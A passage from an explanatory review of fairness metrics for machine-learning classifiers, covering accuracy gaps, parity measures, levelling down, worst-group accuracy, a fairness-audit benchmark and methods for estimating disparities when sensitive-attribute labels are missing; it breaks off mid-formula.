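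There is little reason for a face-recognition model to work better for people called Adam than for people called Steve, so the 7-point gap between their letter groups shows that arbitrary groups can produce gaps too. Alsayed doesn't discuss this.

### What accuracy adds

Demographic parity ignores true outcomes, so it can miss groups that a model serves badly. *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (Ruf and Detyniecki, 2021) gives the example of a model that flags insurance claims as fraudulent. A third of men's claims and a third of women's claims are fraudulent.

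| Measure | Men (42 claims) | Women (21 claims) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged | 31% | 38% | 7 points |
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 50% | 29% | 21 points |
| Honest claims passed | 79% | 57% | 21 points |
| **Accuracy** | **69%** | **48%** | **21 points** |

The model flags men and women at similar rates, so it looks only slightly unfair by demographic parity. But it is much worse at telling honest claims from fraudulent ones for women, and the accuracy gap is three times as large as the demographic parity difference. When one group has higher rates of both false positives and false negatives, the accuracy gap summarizes the disparity well because the two differences don't offset each other. If the base rates are also equal, as they are here, the accuracy gap lies between the differences in the two error rates.

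The accuracy gap doesn't require choosing a favourable outcome, which is also an advantage when the choice would be arbitrary. Gomezjurado Gonzalez, Naganuma and colleagues (2025), in *On Fairness of Task Arithmetic*, compared several ways of adapting trained models, using demographic parity, equalized odds and the accuracy of each subgroup. Their main task was detecting hate speech, where a flag has an obvious meaning, but they also tested age classification from faces. To apply the parity metrics there, they divided people at the age of 30 and made "over 30" the positive class. Neither answer benefits the person in the photograph, to whom what matters is whether the answer is right.

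Demographic parity and equalized odds have multi-class versions, but Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues note that no multi-class standard is as widely accepted as the two-class metrics. Grazioso and colleagues classify equal opportunity as impossible to generalise directly to more than two classes, whereas the accuracy formula is the same for any number of classes.

With three or more classes, the accuracy gap can reveal a problem that both main parity metrics miss. For example, a hospital's triage model might recognise every emergency but label all urgent patients "routine".

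| | Routine patients | Urgent patients | Emergencies | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group J | 60% | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| Group K | 20% | 60% | 20% | 40% |

The model labels 80% of each group "routine" and 20% "emergency", so demographic parity holds. It treats patients with the same true urgency the same way in both groups, so equalized odds holds too. Yet it is wrong about 60% of group K and only 20% of group J. The example uses an exception that Grazioso and colleagues proved: with more than two classes, both parity metrics can hold despite different base rates if the groups differ only in ways that don't affect the model's predictions. They expect this to be very rare in practice. Predictive parity would also reveal the problem, because 75% of the "routine" labels are correct in group J and only 25% in group K.

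The case for using the accuracy gap is therefore strongest for services such as speech recognition, where different kinds of mistakes do similar harm and no output is itself a benefit. The case is weak for loans, bail and medical screening, because one kind of mistake can be far worse than the other. In these areas, an evaluator who has sensitive-attribute labels should report both error rates.

### Errors in the recorded outcomes

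All of these comparisons except demographic parity treat the recorded outcome as the truth. In the COMPAS data, that outcome is a new arrest. Barenstein points out that some people reoffend without getting caught, so the figures may depend on how aggressively the police patrol. If police watch one group more closely, its recorded base rate will be too high relative to the other's.

Suppose 40% of people in each of two groups, J and K, reoffend. Police arrest 90% of the reoffenders in J and 50% of those in K, so the recorded base rates are 36% and 20%. The table compares a model that predicts arrests perfectly with one that predicts reoffending perfectly.

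| | Predicts arrests | Predicts reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against arrest records, J and K | 100% and 100% | 96% and 80% |
| Accuracy against true behaviour, J and K | 96% and 80% | 100% and 100% |
| People labeled high risk, J and K | 36% and 20% | 40% and 40% |

Against arrest records, the model that reproduces unequal policing has no accuracy gap and satisfies equalized odds and predictive parity, while the model that makes no mistakes about behaviour has a gap of 16 points. Any metric that a perfect classifier automatically satisfies has this weakness, because a classifier counts as perfect if it matches every record.

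Demographic parity gives the better answer here, but only because the groups really do reoffend equally often. If they didn't, demographic parity alone wouldn't be enough to distinguish a real difference in reoffending from a difference in policing. It doesn't require true outcomes, and Bargh links this to its use in many legal and professional frameworks.

An evaluator has to find out how the labels were produced and, if possible, compare them with a source that has different errors, because more test data or a better model won't solve the problem. For crime, that source might be a survey in which people report their own offences, and for medicine, a second examination by doctors who haven't seen the first result.

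### Groups whose cases differ in difficulty

Equal accuracy may be impossible even with perfect labels. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model that makes the best possible use of the available information will generally perform differently for different groups, because the cases differ between groups.

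For example, suppose the best possible diagnosis is right for 90% of patients with clear symptoms and 60% of patients with ambiguous ones, in both groups. In group J, 80% of patients have clear symptoms, and in group K, 30% do. Accuracy is (0.8 × 90%) + (0.2 × 60%) = 84% for J and 69% for K. No model can close this 15-point gap by diagnosing group K more accurately, because the information needed to do so doesn't exist.

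Pfohl and colleagues propose a *controlled evaluation* to test explanations of this kind. The evaluator chooses a variable V that might explain the gap, such as the clarity of symptoms, and reweights the whole population so that V is distributed as it is in the group of interest. The statistic is

$$T_a = \mathrm{Acc}(a) - \mathrm{Acc}(\text{population reweighted to match } a).$$

In the example, if the whole population had group K's mix of symptoms, accuracy across the population would fall to 69%. That equals the accuracy for K, so $T_K$ is zero and the clarity of symptoms explains the gap.

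The right choice of V depends on why the groups differ. Pfohl and colleagues analyse several causal situations:

- **The recorded information differs, but its relation to the outcome is the same.** If group K has more ambiguous symptoms, but a given symptom means the same in both groups, controlling for the recorded information X explains the gap.
- **The outcome is more common in one group, but looks the same in both.** Controlling for the true outcome Y explains the gap, as long as the model doesn't use group membership. The first example in this section, with accuracies of 86% and 76%, fits this description.
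- **The same information means different things in different groups.** Neither X nor Y alone explains the gap in general. A model that uses group membership can often make better predictions here, and controlling for its risk score tests whether a given score means the same risk in each group.

A test of the method on US census data compared racial and ethnic groups on two tasks. When the model predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, the recorded information explained much of the difference in performance. When it predicted whether someone had public health insurance, the recorded information generally didn't, and adding race and ethnicity to the model improved predictions for nearly every group. An evaluator who saw only the raw gaps couldn't have told these two cases apart.

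A controlled evaluation can also make a bad model look fair. If developers trained the diagnostic model on too few ambiguous cases, it might be right about only 50% of them when 60% is achievable. Group K would suffer most, since 70% of its patients are ambiguous cases, but $T_K$ would still be zero because the model is equally bad at ambiguous cases in both groups. Pfohl and colleagues warn about this limitation and recommend using controlled evaluation alongside the ordinary comparison.

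The statistic can also be misleadingly small because the comparison population includes the group itself. Suppose accuracy on ambiguous cases is 60% in group J and 50% in group K, and the groups are equally large. Group K's accuracy is 7 points lower than group J's would be on the same mix of symptoms. But most ambiguous cases in the population come from K, so $T_K$ is only −1.6 points.

Data can also be unrepresentative. If a hospital's records include only patients who could afford a visit, accuracy on those records may differ from accuracy among everyone who needs care. Pfohl and colleagues show that both ordinary and controlled evaluations may then be invalid unless the evaluator makes explicit assumptions about who is missing.

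### Choosing between the metrics

The table summarises the metrics for a model whose target differs from the sensitive attribute. When the two are the same, as in gender classification, only the accuracy gap remains a useful comparison. Every metric in the table requires group labels, and a developer can improve any of them by levelling down.

| Metric | Needs, besides group labels | Detects | Misses |
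|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap | Predictions and true outcomes | More mistakes in total for one group | Opposite errors that cancel, and missed cases of a rare outcome |
| Demographic parity | Predictions | Unequal shares of positive predictions | Whether the predictions are correct |
| Equal opportunity | Predictions, true outcomes and a favourable outcome | Unequal chances for people who belong in the positive class | Unequal false-positive rates |
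| Equalized odds | Predictions and true outcomes | Unequal rates of either kind of error | Unequal total mistakes caused by different base rates |
| Predictive parity | Predictions, true outcomes and a positive class | Positive predictions that are less reliable for one group | Unequal false-positive and false-negative rates |

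## Using the gap to choose between models

When a developer chooses between several trained versions of a model, the version with the smallest accuracy gap may look the fairest. Suppose there are two versions and two groups of equal size.

| Model | Group J | Group K | Overall | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 85% | 90% | 10 points |
| B | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 points |

Model B makes 20 mistakes per 100 people in each group, while model A makes 5 in group J and 15 in group K. Ranking by the gap therefore favors B, even though B is less accurate for both groups.

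The developer could even close A's gap without training a second model. Reversing a random one in nine of A's yes-or-no answers for group J would lower J's accuracy to 85% and make the gap zero. When someone changes a model, the change in the gap is

$$\Delta\mathrm{Gap} = \Delta\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{best}} - \Delta\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{worst}},$$

where "best" and "worst" mean the highest and lowest group accuracy before and after the change. The gap narrows by 5 points if the lowest accuracy rises by 5 points, and also if the highest falls by 5.

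### Levelling down

Reversing A's answers to close the gap would be levelling down. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) borrow this term from philosophy in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*. Some papers use it only for cases where every group ends up worse off.

The main example in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. The developers can first change the least certain "low risk" predictions for Black patients to "high risk", which finds more cancers but causes some false alarms. If a difference remains, they can also change some white patients' predictions from "high risk" to "low risk". This second step makes the detection rates equal, but it finds no additional cancers and misses some that the system would have caught.

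Developers can take the second step unintentionally, because a requirement of equality doesn't specify a level. Detection rates of 50% in both groups satisfy it as well as rates of 90% in both. Developers usually choose the most accurate model that is equal enough. If a model is right about a yes-or-no case with probability p, reversing its answer loses 2p − 1 correct answers on average, which is 0.1 at 55% confidence and 0.8 at 90%. Reversing uncertain answers in both groups, in opposite directions, therefore loses fewer correct answers than reversing confident answers in the worse-served group alone. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a 2017 proof that this strategy is optimal for a model whose confidence scores are correct.

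The problem can be worse when the target is equal accuracy. A developer can always find more cancers by predicting "high risk" more often, but no similar adjustment always raises accuracy. If the predictions for the worse-served group are already as good as the data allow, as in the earlier example of patients with ambiguous symptoms, the model can close the gap only by making more mistakes in the other group.

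Mittelstadt and colleagues also ran the standard demonstrations of two fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In both, the correction raised the rate for one sex and lowered it for the other. They concede that one can't tell from these results whether the losses were necessary for the gains, which they blame on the habit of publishing only the difference between groups. They don't object to using a gap as a warning that a model may be harming someone, only to using it to decide which model to deploy.

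Something similar happened in a deployed system when Meta, under a legal settlement, changed how it delivers ads for opportunities such as housing. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the change improved the settlement's compliance metrics but raised advertisers' costs, so people saw fewer of these ads.

### Evidence from images and tables

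In earlier experiments, *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) tested seven kinds of fairness correction on the CelebA photographs, using networks that recognise 13 facial attributes. Every existing method tested lowered accuracy for both men and women compared with the same network without the correction. The sex with higher accuracy lost more, so the fairness figures could improve even though accuracy fell for both.

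They attribute this to the size of modern networks. A large network classifies almost every training image correctly, so there is no difference in training error rates for a correction to remove. The gap on new images depends on how well the network generalises for each group. Anything that disrupts training can worsen generalisation for both groups and still narrow the gap, since even random guessing satisfies equalized odds.

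Zietlow and colleagues therefore tried to improve generalisation directly by adding synthetic faces that blend several similar real ones. Their adaptive version adds more faces for whichever group currently has the lowest accuracy. The table shows averages over 32 attributes.

| Groups and training images | Training | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Equal-opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
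| Men and women, 10,000 images | Standard | 89.4% | 85.7% | 23.2 points |
| | Synthetic faces | 89.6% | 85.9% | 25.0 |
| Sex and true class combined, 160,000 images | Standard | 87.4% | 61.7% | 22.0 |
| | Synthetic faces | 85.8% | 68.1% | 12.3 |

In the first comparison, both accuracies rose slightly while the equal-opportunity gap between men and women widened by 1.8 points. Anyone who chose the model with the smaller gap would have kept the less accurate one. In the second comparison, worst-group accuracy rose by 6.3 points and overall accuracy fell by 1.6 points, which is a real trade-off between groups.

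General improvements can help just as much. In a separate test, RandAugment, a standard set of random image distortions not designed for fairness, raised worst-group accuracy from 89.2% to 90.2%, while synthetic faces alone raised it to 89.6%.

Levelling down is not inevitable, however. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) applied each of eight correction methods to 32 tasks with one sensitive attribute, using tabular data such as census and credit records. The methods mostly moved favourable predictions from the advantaged group to the disadvantaged group. The share of people who received the favourable prediction rose significantly for the disadvantaged group in 64% of the 256 cases and fell for the advantaged group in 52%. Changes in the opposite directions were rare, at 3% and 7%.

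Chen and colleagues measured favourable predictions, true-positive rates and false-positive rates, not accuracy, so their results don't show that the disadvantaged groups got more accurate predictions. With one method, FairSMOTE, the disadvantaged groups' true-positive rate rose by 8.1 points on average and their false-positive rate by 5.0. A group with those changes would gain accuracy only if more than 38% of its members had a positive true outcome.

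In another experiment, applying the best recent method to the disadvantaged group alone kept that group's gains without making the other group worse off. Overall accuracy was about the same as when the method was applied to everyone. But this approach requires each person's group label at the time of the decision.

### Maximizing worst-group accuracy

Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging a model by its error rate in the worst-served group. Training a model to make that error as small as possible is called *minimax fairness*:

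$$\min_{f}\,\max_{g}\; P\bigl(f(X)\neq Y \mid G=g\bigr),$$

where f is the model and X the information it uses. This is the same as maximizing worst-group accuracy. By this standard, A beats B by 85% to 80%. Reversing A's answers for group J would achieve nothing, because lowering another group's accuracy can never raise the lowest one.

Minimax fairness also has a provable advantage over equal accuracy. Suppose some model has the same error rate, e, in every group. The minimax choice from the same set of models has an error rate of at most e in its worst group, so it is at least as accurate for every group.

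The main drawback of minimax fairness is that it ignores everyone outside the worst-served group. Suppose 9,500 people belong to a large group and 500 to a small one. One model is 90% accurate for the large group and 70% for the small one, and another is 75% and 71% accurate. Minimax fairness favours the second model, which makes 5 fewer mistakes in the small group and 1,425 more in the large one. It also can't distinguish between two models with the same worst-group accuracy, even if one is far better for all the other groups. The lowest measured accuracy also depends partly on chance, as the gap does.

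Training for the worst case without group labels brings further problems. Barrainkua, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Fairness Guarantees Without Demographics in Classification*, analyse *robust optimization*, which replaces the groups with a set U of populations that the model might face:

$$\min_{f}\,\max_{p\in U}\; \mathrm{E}_p\bigl[\text{loss}(f(X),Y)\bigr].$$

Most existing methods, including Lahoti and colleagues' ARL, form these populations by giving some training cases more weight than others. Barrainkua and colleagues argue that this makes the models too pessimistic, because the methods usually place no explicit limit on how far the weighted data can depart from the real data. The usual logarithmic loss makes this worse because it penalizes some mistakes much more than others. A mistake adds 0.9 to the loss if the model gave the correct answer a probability of 40%, but 4.6,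 about five times as much, if it gave 1%. A few outliers or wrongly labeled cases can therefore dominate the training.

Their own method, SPECTRE, counts mistakes directly and considers only populations whose average features stay within a chosen distance of the training data's. On 40 census tasks from 20 US states, it improved accuracy for the most vulnerable groups by up to 20–40% over XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, while overall accuracy fell by at most 1–4%. SPECTRE did not improve worst-group accuracy on COMPAS, where its best version reached 59.0% for the worst-served race and ordinary logistic regression reached 59.5%. A model trained on a single race did poorly for most races, and reweighting can't help a group whose outcomes the model can't learn.

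Results on a German credit dataset show how badly the gap can rank real models. The groups combine sex and marital status, and the figures are averages over ten splits of the data. Adding the gap to worst-group accuracy gives best-group accuracy.

| Model | Overall accuracy | Worst group | Best group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPECTRE (one of four versions) | 70.6% | 62.0% | 75.0% | 13.0 points |
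| FairEns | 52.7% | 44.0% | 57.5% | 13.5 |
| BPF | 47.1% | 41.4% | 58.2% | 16.8 |
| ARL | 74.0% | 60.9% | 80.4% | 19.5 |
| XGBoost | 73.5% | 55.1% | 78.4% | 23.3 |

FairEns, which combines several neural networks, and BPF, a robust-optimization method, both have smaller gaps than ARL and XGBoost. Yet their accuracy for their best-served group is only about 3 points higher than XGBoost's accuracy for its worst-served group. BPF is designed to protect the worst-served group, but its accuracy for that group is 14 points lower than XGBoost's, which also supports the charge of pessimism.

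### The egalitarian reply

Strict egalitarians, who hold that inequality is bad in itself, would say that B is better than A in at least one respect, even though B benefits nobody. Critics usually object that an outcome can't be better if it is better for no one. Most egalitarians avoid the dispute because they also value welfare, so they can accept that B is more equal and still prefer A.

A more practical reply is that inequality can damage people's standing as equal citizens, and that levelling down sometimes repairs the damage. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of Benton County, Oregon, which stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while a court considered whether same-sex couples could marry. Supporters of same-sex marriage saw this as a temporary step towards extending the right to everyone. But levelling down can also express contempt. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi,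 to desegregate its swimming pools, the city closed them all.

Relative accuracy matters most when people compete for something scarce. Suppose an employer has ten jobs to fill and its model recognises strong candidates more reliably in group J than in group K. Some strong candidates in K may therefore lose jobs to people in J, and making the model less accurate for J could help those candidates in K. This would not be pure levelling down, because it would transfer jobs from one group to the other. Medical diagnosis usually involves no such competition, because a missed cancer in one patient doesn't improve another patient's diagnosis. Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that levelling down can rarely be justified in the decisions people currently use machine learning to make.

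### An audit benchmark with reruns for comparison

In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) tested the use of fairness audits to choose between models when some sensitive-attribute labels are missing. The benchmark has four tasks based on US census data: predicting income, employment, public health coverage and whether someone has changed address. Each task uses 28 splits of the data by year or state, with five random seeds per split, which makes 560 combinations, or "clusters".

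In each cluster, the audit compared ordinary training with four corrections. *Reweighing* gives some training cases more weight. Two mixing methods blend real cases into artificial ones, either from different states and years or from different demographic groups. The last, *equalized-odds thresholding*, sets a separate decision threshold for each group to make error rates as equal as possible. Tomar measured results by race, by sex and for each combination of the two, called a cell. Excluding cells with fewer than 25 people in the test data left about 12 of the 18 possible cells on average.

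Compared with ordinary training, thresholding reduced the equalized-odds gap between cells by 8.7 points, but it lowered both overall accuracy and accuracy in the worst-off cell by 13.3 points. The difference between the two accuracies therefore stayed the same, so an auditor who looked only at differences in accuracy could have missed the loss. These figures are averages, and the losses varied somewhat between tasks. For income, the worst-off cell lost 13.2 points and the population 9.5, while for employment the worst-off cell lost 8.5 and the population 9.2.

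Part of the loss arises because the thresholding method maximizes *balanced accuracy*, the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates, while the other methods aim for ordinary accuracy. Measured by balanced accuracy, thresholding still lost 5.7 points overall and 3.2 in the worst-off cell. Tomar concludes that thresholding levels down instead of moving harm onto one group.

Tomar's most useful idea is to compare every result with a rerun of the audit that uses a different seed and complete labels.

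| Result | Rate in the audit | Rate between reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholding narrows a race or sex gap but makes results worse across cells | 94.2% | 55.0% |
| The same, counting only models within 1 point of ordinary training's accuracy | 61.7% | 55.0% |
| The worst-off cell changes, in cases where thresholding lowered worst-cell accuracy | 73.4% | 58.4% |
| The audit recommends a different method after labels are hidden | 37.3% | 53.8% |

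The first row counts cases where a gap by race or sex shrank by at least 1 point while the matching gap between cells grew by at least 1 point or worst-cell accuracy fell by at least half a point. Thresholding's rate was 94.2%, but only 1.7% of its improvements came from models that stayed within 1 point of ordinary accuracy. Among those, the rate was 61.7%, with a confidence interval of 53.5% to 70.1%, so it can't be distinguished from the rerun rate. A limit on lost accuracy would have excluded almost all the harmful models.

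Together, the other corrections have a rate of 46.9%, which is below the rerun rate, as Tomar writes. But mixing by demographic group reached 65.4%, and its rate is below the matching rerun rate only when measured with balanced accuracy instead of ordinary accuracy.

Tomar concludes that only one effect remains after these comparisons, a change in which cell is worst off. The rate of this change is 73.4%, with a confidence interval of 71.2% to 75.7%, which doesn't overlap with the 52.8% to 63.8% for reruns. A different group can therefore become the worst off while worst-group accuracy stays the same.

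Tomar removed the labels of 20% to 100% of people, either at random or more often for people outside the largest cell. The audit then chose a method again, using one of four criteria. As long as some labels remained, its choice changed less often than it did between reruns with complete labels. It changed in 20.1% of cases when 80% of people still had labels and in 42.2% when 10% did. With no labels, it changed in 60.2% of cases, which exceeded the rerun rate. Some of these changes were between identical models, because without labels, reweighing and mixing by group produce exactly the same model as ordinary training, and the audit broke ties alphabetically. Counting the identical models as one reduces the rate to 43.7%.

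Tomar hid the labels only from the training and correction methods and used all of them to measure the models and choose between them, so these results don't show that an auditor can manage without demographic data. The comparison between rerunning and hiding labels is also uneven, because a rerun changes both the sample of people and the seed, while hiding labels leaves the sample unchanged. Reruns on a fixed sample would probably have changed the recommendation less often.

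Worst-group accuracy was an unstable criterion. When the audit used it to choose a method, two reruns with complete labels led to different choices 66.1% of the time, compared with 33.6% for demographic parity. Many candidates probably had such similar scores that small changes in the data reversed their order.

### A selection rule

A developer can avoid most of these problems by using overall accuracy, worst-group accuracy and the gap together, in this order:

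1. **Set limits in advance.** Choose the groups, the minimum group size, the lowest acceptable accuracy for any group, and the largest acceptable loss of overall accuracy compared with ordinary training.
2. **Train each candidate several times** and measure every group's accuracy on validation data.
3. **Reject candidates that break either limit.** The limit on overall accuracy rules out models like B, and also the minimax choice that made 1,425 extra mistakes to avoid five.
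4. **Choose the highest worst-group accuracy.** Treat candidates as tied if they differ by no more than chance could explain.
5. **Break ties by overall accuracy, and then by the gap.**
6. **Measure the chosen model on new test data,** since the winner of a close comparison has often been lucky. Publish every group's accuracy beside the figure for ordinary training.

The gap has to be the last criterion because, if two models have the same worst-group accuracy, the one with the smaller gap is less accurate for its best-served group. A smaller gap means that the model spreads its mistakes more evenly only if overall accuracy is also the same. The gap is still worth calculating for every candidate, because a gap that narrows while the lowest accuracy stays the same is a sign of levelling down.

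Suppose a bank starts with XGBoost and will accept a loss of 1 point in overall accuracy. Of the five models in the German credit table, only XGBoost and ARL qualify, and the bank chooses ARL because its worst-group accuracy is 5.8 points higher. If the bank will accept a loss of 3 points, SPECTRE qualifies too. Its worst-group accuracy is 1.1 points higher than ARL's, but both figures vary by about 7 or 8 points between splits, so the bank treats them as tied and chooses ARL for its higher overall accuracy. If the bank requires at least 65% accuracy in every group, no model passes. It would then have to collect more data on the worst-served group, which is the other recommendation of Zietlow and colleagues.

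## Estimating parity metrics with few or no sensitive-attribute labels

A parity metric describes groups, so an evaluator doesn't always need to know each person's group to estimate it. Published totals or a second dataset can be enough to calculate a range that must contain the metric. Guesses about which group each person belongs to, or true labels for a small sample, can give an estimate. The methods below start with those that need the least data.

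### Bounds from group totals

Suppose a health insurer uses a secret model to flag people at risk of diabetes and publishes only the share of people it flags in each US state. Government agencies publish the share of people in each state who have diabetes. *Bounding the Fairness of a Classifier Using Population-Level Statistics* (Sabato and Yom-Tov, 2026) uses this example to show that these state-level figures can prove a violation of equalized odds, even if nobody outside the company sees individual predictions.

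The published shares are enough to calculate demographic parity directly. If equalized odds held, every state would have the same TPR and FPR. The share flagged in state g would then be

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=g) = \pi_g\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi_g)\,\mathrm{FPR},$$

so a graph of the share flagged against the base rate would be a straight line. Suppose three states have base rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, and the model flags 12%, 19% and 35% of their residents. The first two states fit a TPR of 75% and an FPR of 5%, but with those rates the model would flag 26% of people in the third state. Equalized odds can't hold.

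Sabato and Yom-Tov's program finds the least unfairness consistent with the totals, where unfairness is the share of the population that the model treats differently from a common baseline. The result is a lower bound, so it can prove that a model is unfair but not that it is fair. The method assumes that the totals are correct and describe the same population.

The bound works best with many groups. Sabato, Treister and Yom-Tov (2022), in *Fairness and Unfairness in Binary and Multiclass Classification*, tested it on more than 800 classifiers trained on US census data, grouping people by the state where they worked. The median bound was 48% of the true unfairness for linear models and 23% for decision trees. With only two groups, a straight line always fits the totals, so they rule out equalized odds only if the line implies a rate below 0% or above 100%. For an income classifier on the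 Adult census data, the true unfairness by sex was 5.10%, but the bound was 0.52%.

Totals constrain the accuracy gap even less. If a group has base rate π and the model makes positive predictions for a share p of it, accuracy can be anywhere from |1 − π − p| to 1 − |π − p|. In the Adult experiment, 10.9% of women had high incomes and the model predicted high incomes for 8.5%, compared with 30.0% and 27.2% for men. Accuracy could therefore be between 81% and 98% for women and between 43% and 97% for men, so the gap could be anywhere from 0 to 55 points.

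### Bounds from datasets that share a variable

A bank may know its applicants' savings and occupation but not their ethnicity, while a census records occupation and ethnicity but not savings. Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Internal Data*, link two such datasets through the variable they share. Their program generates combinations of savings, occupation and ethnicity that fit both datasets and calculates demographic parity for each. The lowest and highest values are the bounds of a range, and statisticians call finding such a range instead of a single value *partial identification*.

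Suppose the bank approves 40% of applicants in one occupation, and 30% of people in that occupation belong to an ethnic minority. The bank might be approving every minority applicant or none, so the minority's approval rate could be anywhere from 57 percentage points below the majority's to 86 points above it. If the bank approved 95% of applicants instead, the range would be only 17 points below to 7 points above. The bounds are narrow only if the shared variable, here occupation, almost determines either the decision or the group.

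The method assumes that both datasets describe the same population. If the share of people in each occupation differs between them, Ramineni and colleagues keep the census figures and use the bank's data only for the distribution of savings within each occupation.

In 25,000 simulated audits with three two-valued variables, the bounds always contained the true demographic parity difference, but they were 57 points wide on average. When the average of the possible values was used as an estimate, its error averaged 0.2 points, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The average error was small because the simulation drew its populations at random and errors in opposite directions cancelled out. This is not very reassuring for a real audit, which concerns one population whose true difference may be far from the middle of its range.

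Even a wide range of possible values can be enough to determine whether a fairness threshold is met. In an example with the Adult data, every possible value of disparate impact was below 0.8, which violates the 80% rule. More data could not have changed that conclusion, provided the two datasets were accurate.

An auditor can get a single estimate by assuming that savings and ethnicity are unrelated among people with the same occupation. When Ramineni and colleagues made this kind of assumption on real data, their estimate of disparate impact was off by 0.047 for sex on Adult and by almost nothing for race on COMPAS. Without people's true labels, an auditor can't check whether the assumption holds.

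### Proxy labels

A *proxy label* is a guess at a person's sensitive attribute, made from other data such as a name, address or photograph. In US lending and health research, a common method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines two census figures:

$$P(\text{race} \mid \text{surname, area}) \propto P(\text{race} \mid \text{surname}) \times P(\text{area} \mid \text{race}).$$

Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are Black and 40% are white. A neighbourhood is home to 1 in 10,000 Black Americans and 4 in 10,000 white Americans. Multiplying the two figures for each race gives a ratio of 0.6 to 1.6, so a resident with that surname has a 27% chance of being Black. This calculation assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race.

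The simplest audit treats the guesses as if they were true labels. Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information*, worked out how this affects the gap in true-positive rates. Their calculation assumes that, among people with the same group and true outcome, mistakes in the proxy labels are unrelated to the model's predictions. The measured gap then shrinks, as it did between hospitals with mixed patients. If both groups have the same number of truly positive people,

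$$\mathrm{Gap}_{\text{proxy}} = \frac{|1-g_1-g_2|}{1-(g_1-g_2)^2}\;\mathrm{Gap}_{\text{true}},$$

where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the shares of each group's truly positive members who get the wrong label. If the proxy mislabels 10% of each group, a true gap of 20 points looks like 16. If it mislabels 20% of one group and nobody in the other, the gap looks like 16.7 points. For the same total number of mistakes, a proxy that is equally accurate for both groups gives the *worse* estimate.

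### When the proxy and the model make related mistakes

In practice, the proxy and the model often make related mistakes because they use the same information. Awasthi and colleagues trained a classifier to predict income on the Adult data and compared its true-positive rates for women and men. The true difference was 11.5 points. They then replaced the recorded gender with guesses from seven other classifiers, five of which are in this table.

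| Classifier used to guess gender | Accuracy of the guesses | Estimated difference | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, three features | 82.7% | 12.0 points | +0.5 |
| Neural network | 83.4% | 10.3 | −1.2 |
| Support vector machine | 83.8% | 20.5 | +9.0 |
| Logistic regression, all features | 84.3% | 14.5 | +3.0 |
| Random forest | 84.5% | 12.4 | +0.9 |

The least accurate guesses gave the best estimate of the difference. The support vector machine was about as accurate as the other classifiers but estimated the difference at almost twice its true size. Six of the seven classifiers overestimated it. Mistakes unrelated to the income predictions can only shrink the estimated difference, so the mistakes behind these overestimates must have been related to those predictions.

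For example, suppose 100 women and 100 men have high incomes, and the income model correctly identifies 60 of each as high earners, so there is no gap. The gender classifier relies on occupation and labels 20 of the women as men because they work in well-paid, mostly male occupations. The income model also relies on occupation, so it identifies all 20 as high earners. The gender classifier labels 20 of the men as women because they work in low-paid, mostly female occupations, and the income model misses all of them. The income model then appears to identify 60 + 20 = 80 of the 100 people labeled men and 40 of the 100 labeled women. Although the proxy labels are 80% accurate, the measured gap is 40 percentage points.

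Proxy errors that are related to the model's errors can also hide a gap. Suppose the model recognised 80 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and the proxy labelled 20 of the recognised men as women and 20 of the unrecognised women as men. The measured recognition rate would be 60% for both groups.

More accurate guesses of group membership don't necessarily make the estimated gap more accurate. Awasthi and colleagues prove that even the best possible guesses can produce an estimated gap of 100 points when the true gap is zero. They also prove that an evaluator with only predictions, true outcomes and guessed groups generally can't rule out either extreme, so the evaluator also needs some information about the mistakes in the guesses.

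### Equalized-odds bounds from an imperfect predictor

*Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors* (Bharti, Yi and Sulam, 2022) uses the proxy's error rates to calculate the largest possible violation of equalized odds. The method allows for any relationship between the proxy's mistakes and the model's.

Suppose a hospital has test data on 10,000 patients, 4,000 of whom have a disease, but no record of their sex. A program predicts that 2,000 of the sick patients are men and 2,000 are women. The diagnostic model detects the disease in 1,600 of the predicted men and 1,400 of the predicted women, so its true-positive rates for the predicted groups are 80% and 70%.

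The program's developer tested it on other data that recorded sex. In that test, 1% of all patients were women the program labeled as men, and 1% were men it labeled as women. If the rates are the same in the hospital's data, there are 100 mistakes of each kind. Nobody knows which patients were mislabeled, so in the worst case all 200 are sick.

The gap is largest if the diagnostic model missed all 100 women labeled men and detected all 100 men labeled women. Once everyone is in the correct group, the model has detected 1,700 of 2,000 men (85%) and 1,300 of 2,000 women (65%), a gap of 20 points. In the opposite case, it has detected 1,500 people in each group and the gap is zero. The true gap must be between 0 and 20 points.

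For the general formula, let 1 stand for men and 0 for women, and let  be the guessed sex. The two error rates are

$$U_1 = P(\hat{A}=1, A=0), \qquad U_0 = P(\hat{A}=0, A=1), \qquad \Delta U = U_0-U_1.$$

Write $\hat{r}_i$ for the share of all patients who are sick and have guessed sex i, and $\hat{\alpha}_i$ for the true-positive rate among them. Then define

$$B = \frac{\hat{r}_1\hat{\alpha}_1}{\hat{r}_1+\Delta U} - \frac{\hat{r}_0\hat{\alpha}_0}{\hat{r}_0-\Delta U}, \qquad S = \frac{1}{\hat{r}_1+\Delta U}+\frac{1}{\hat{r}_0-\Delta U}.$$

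The bounds are

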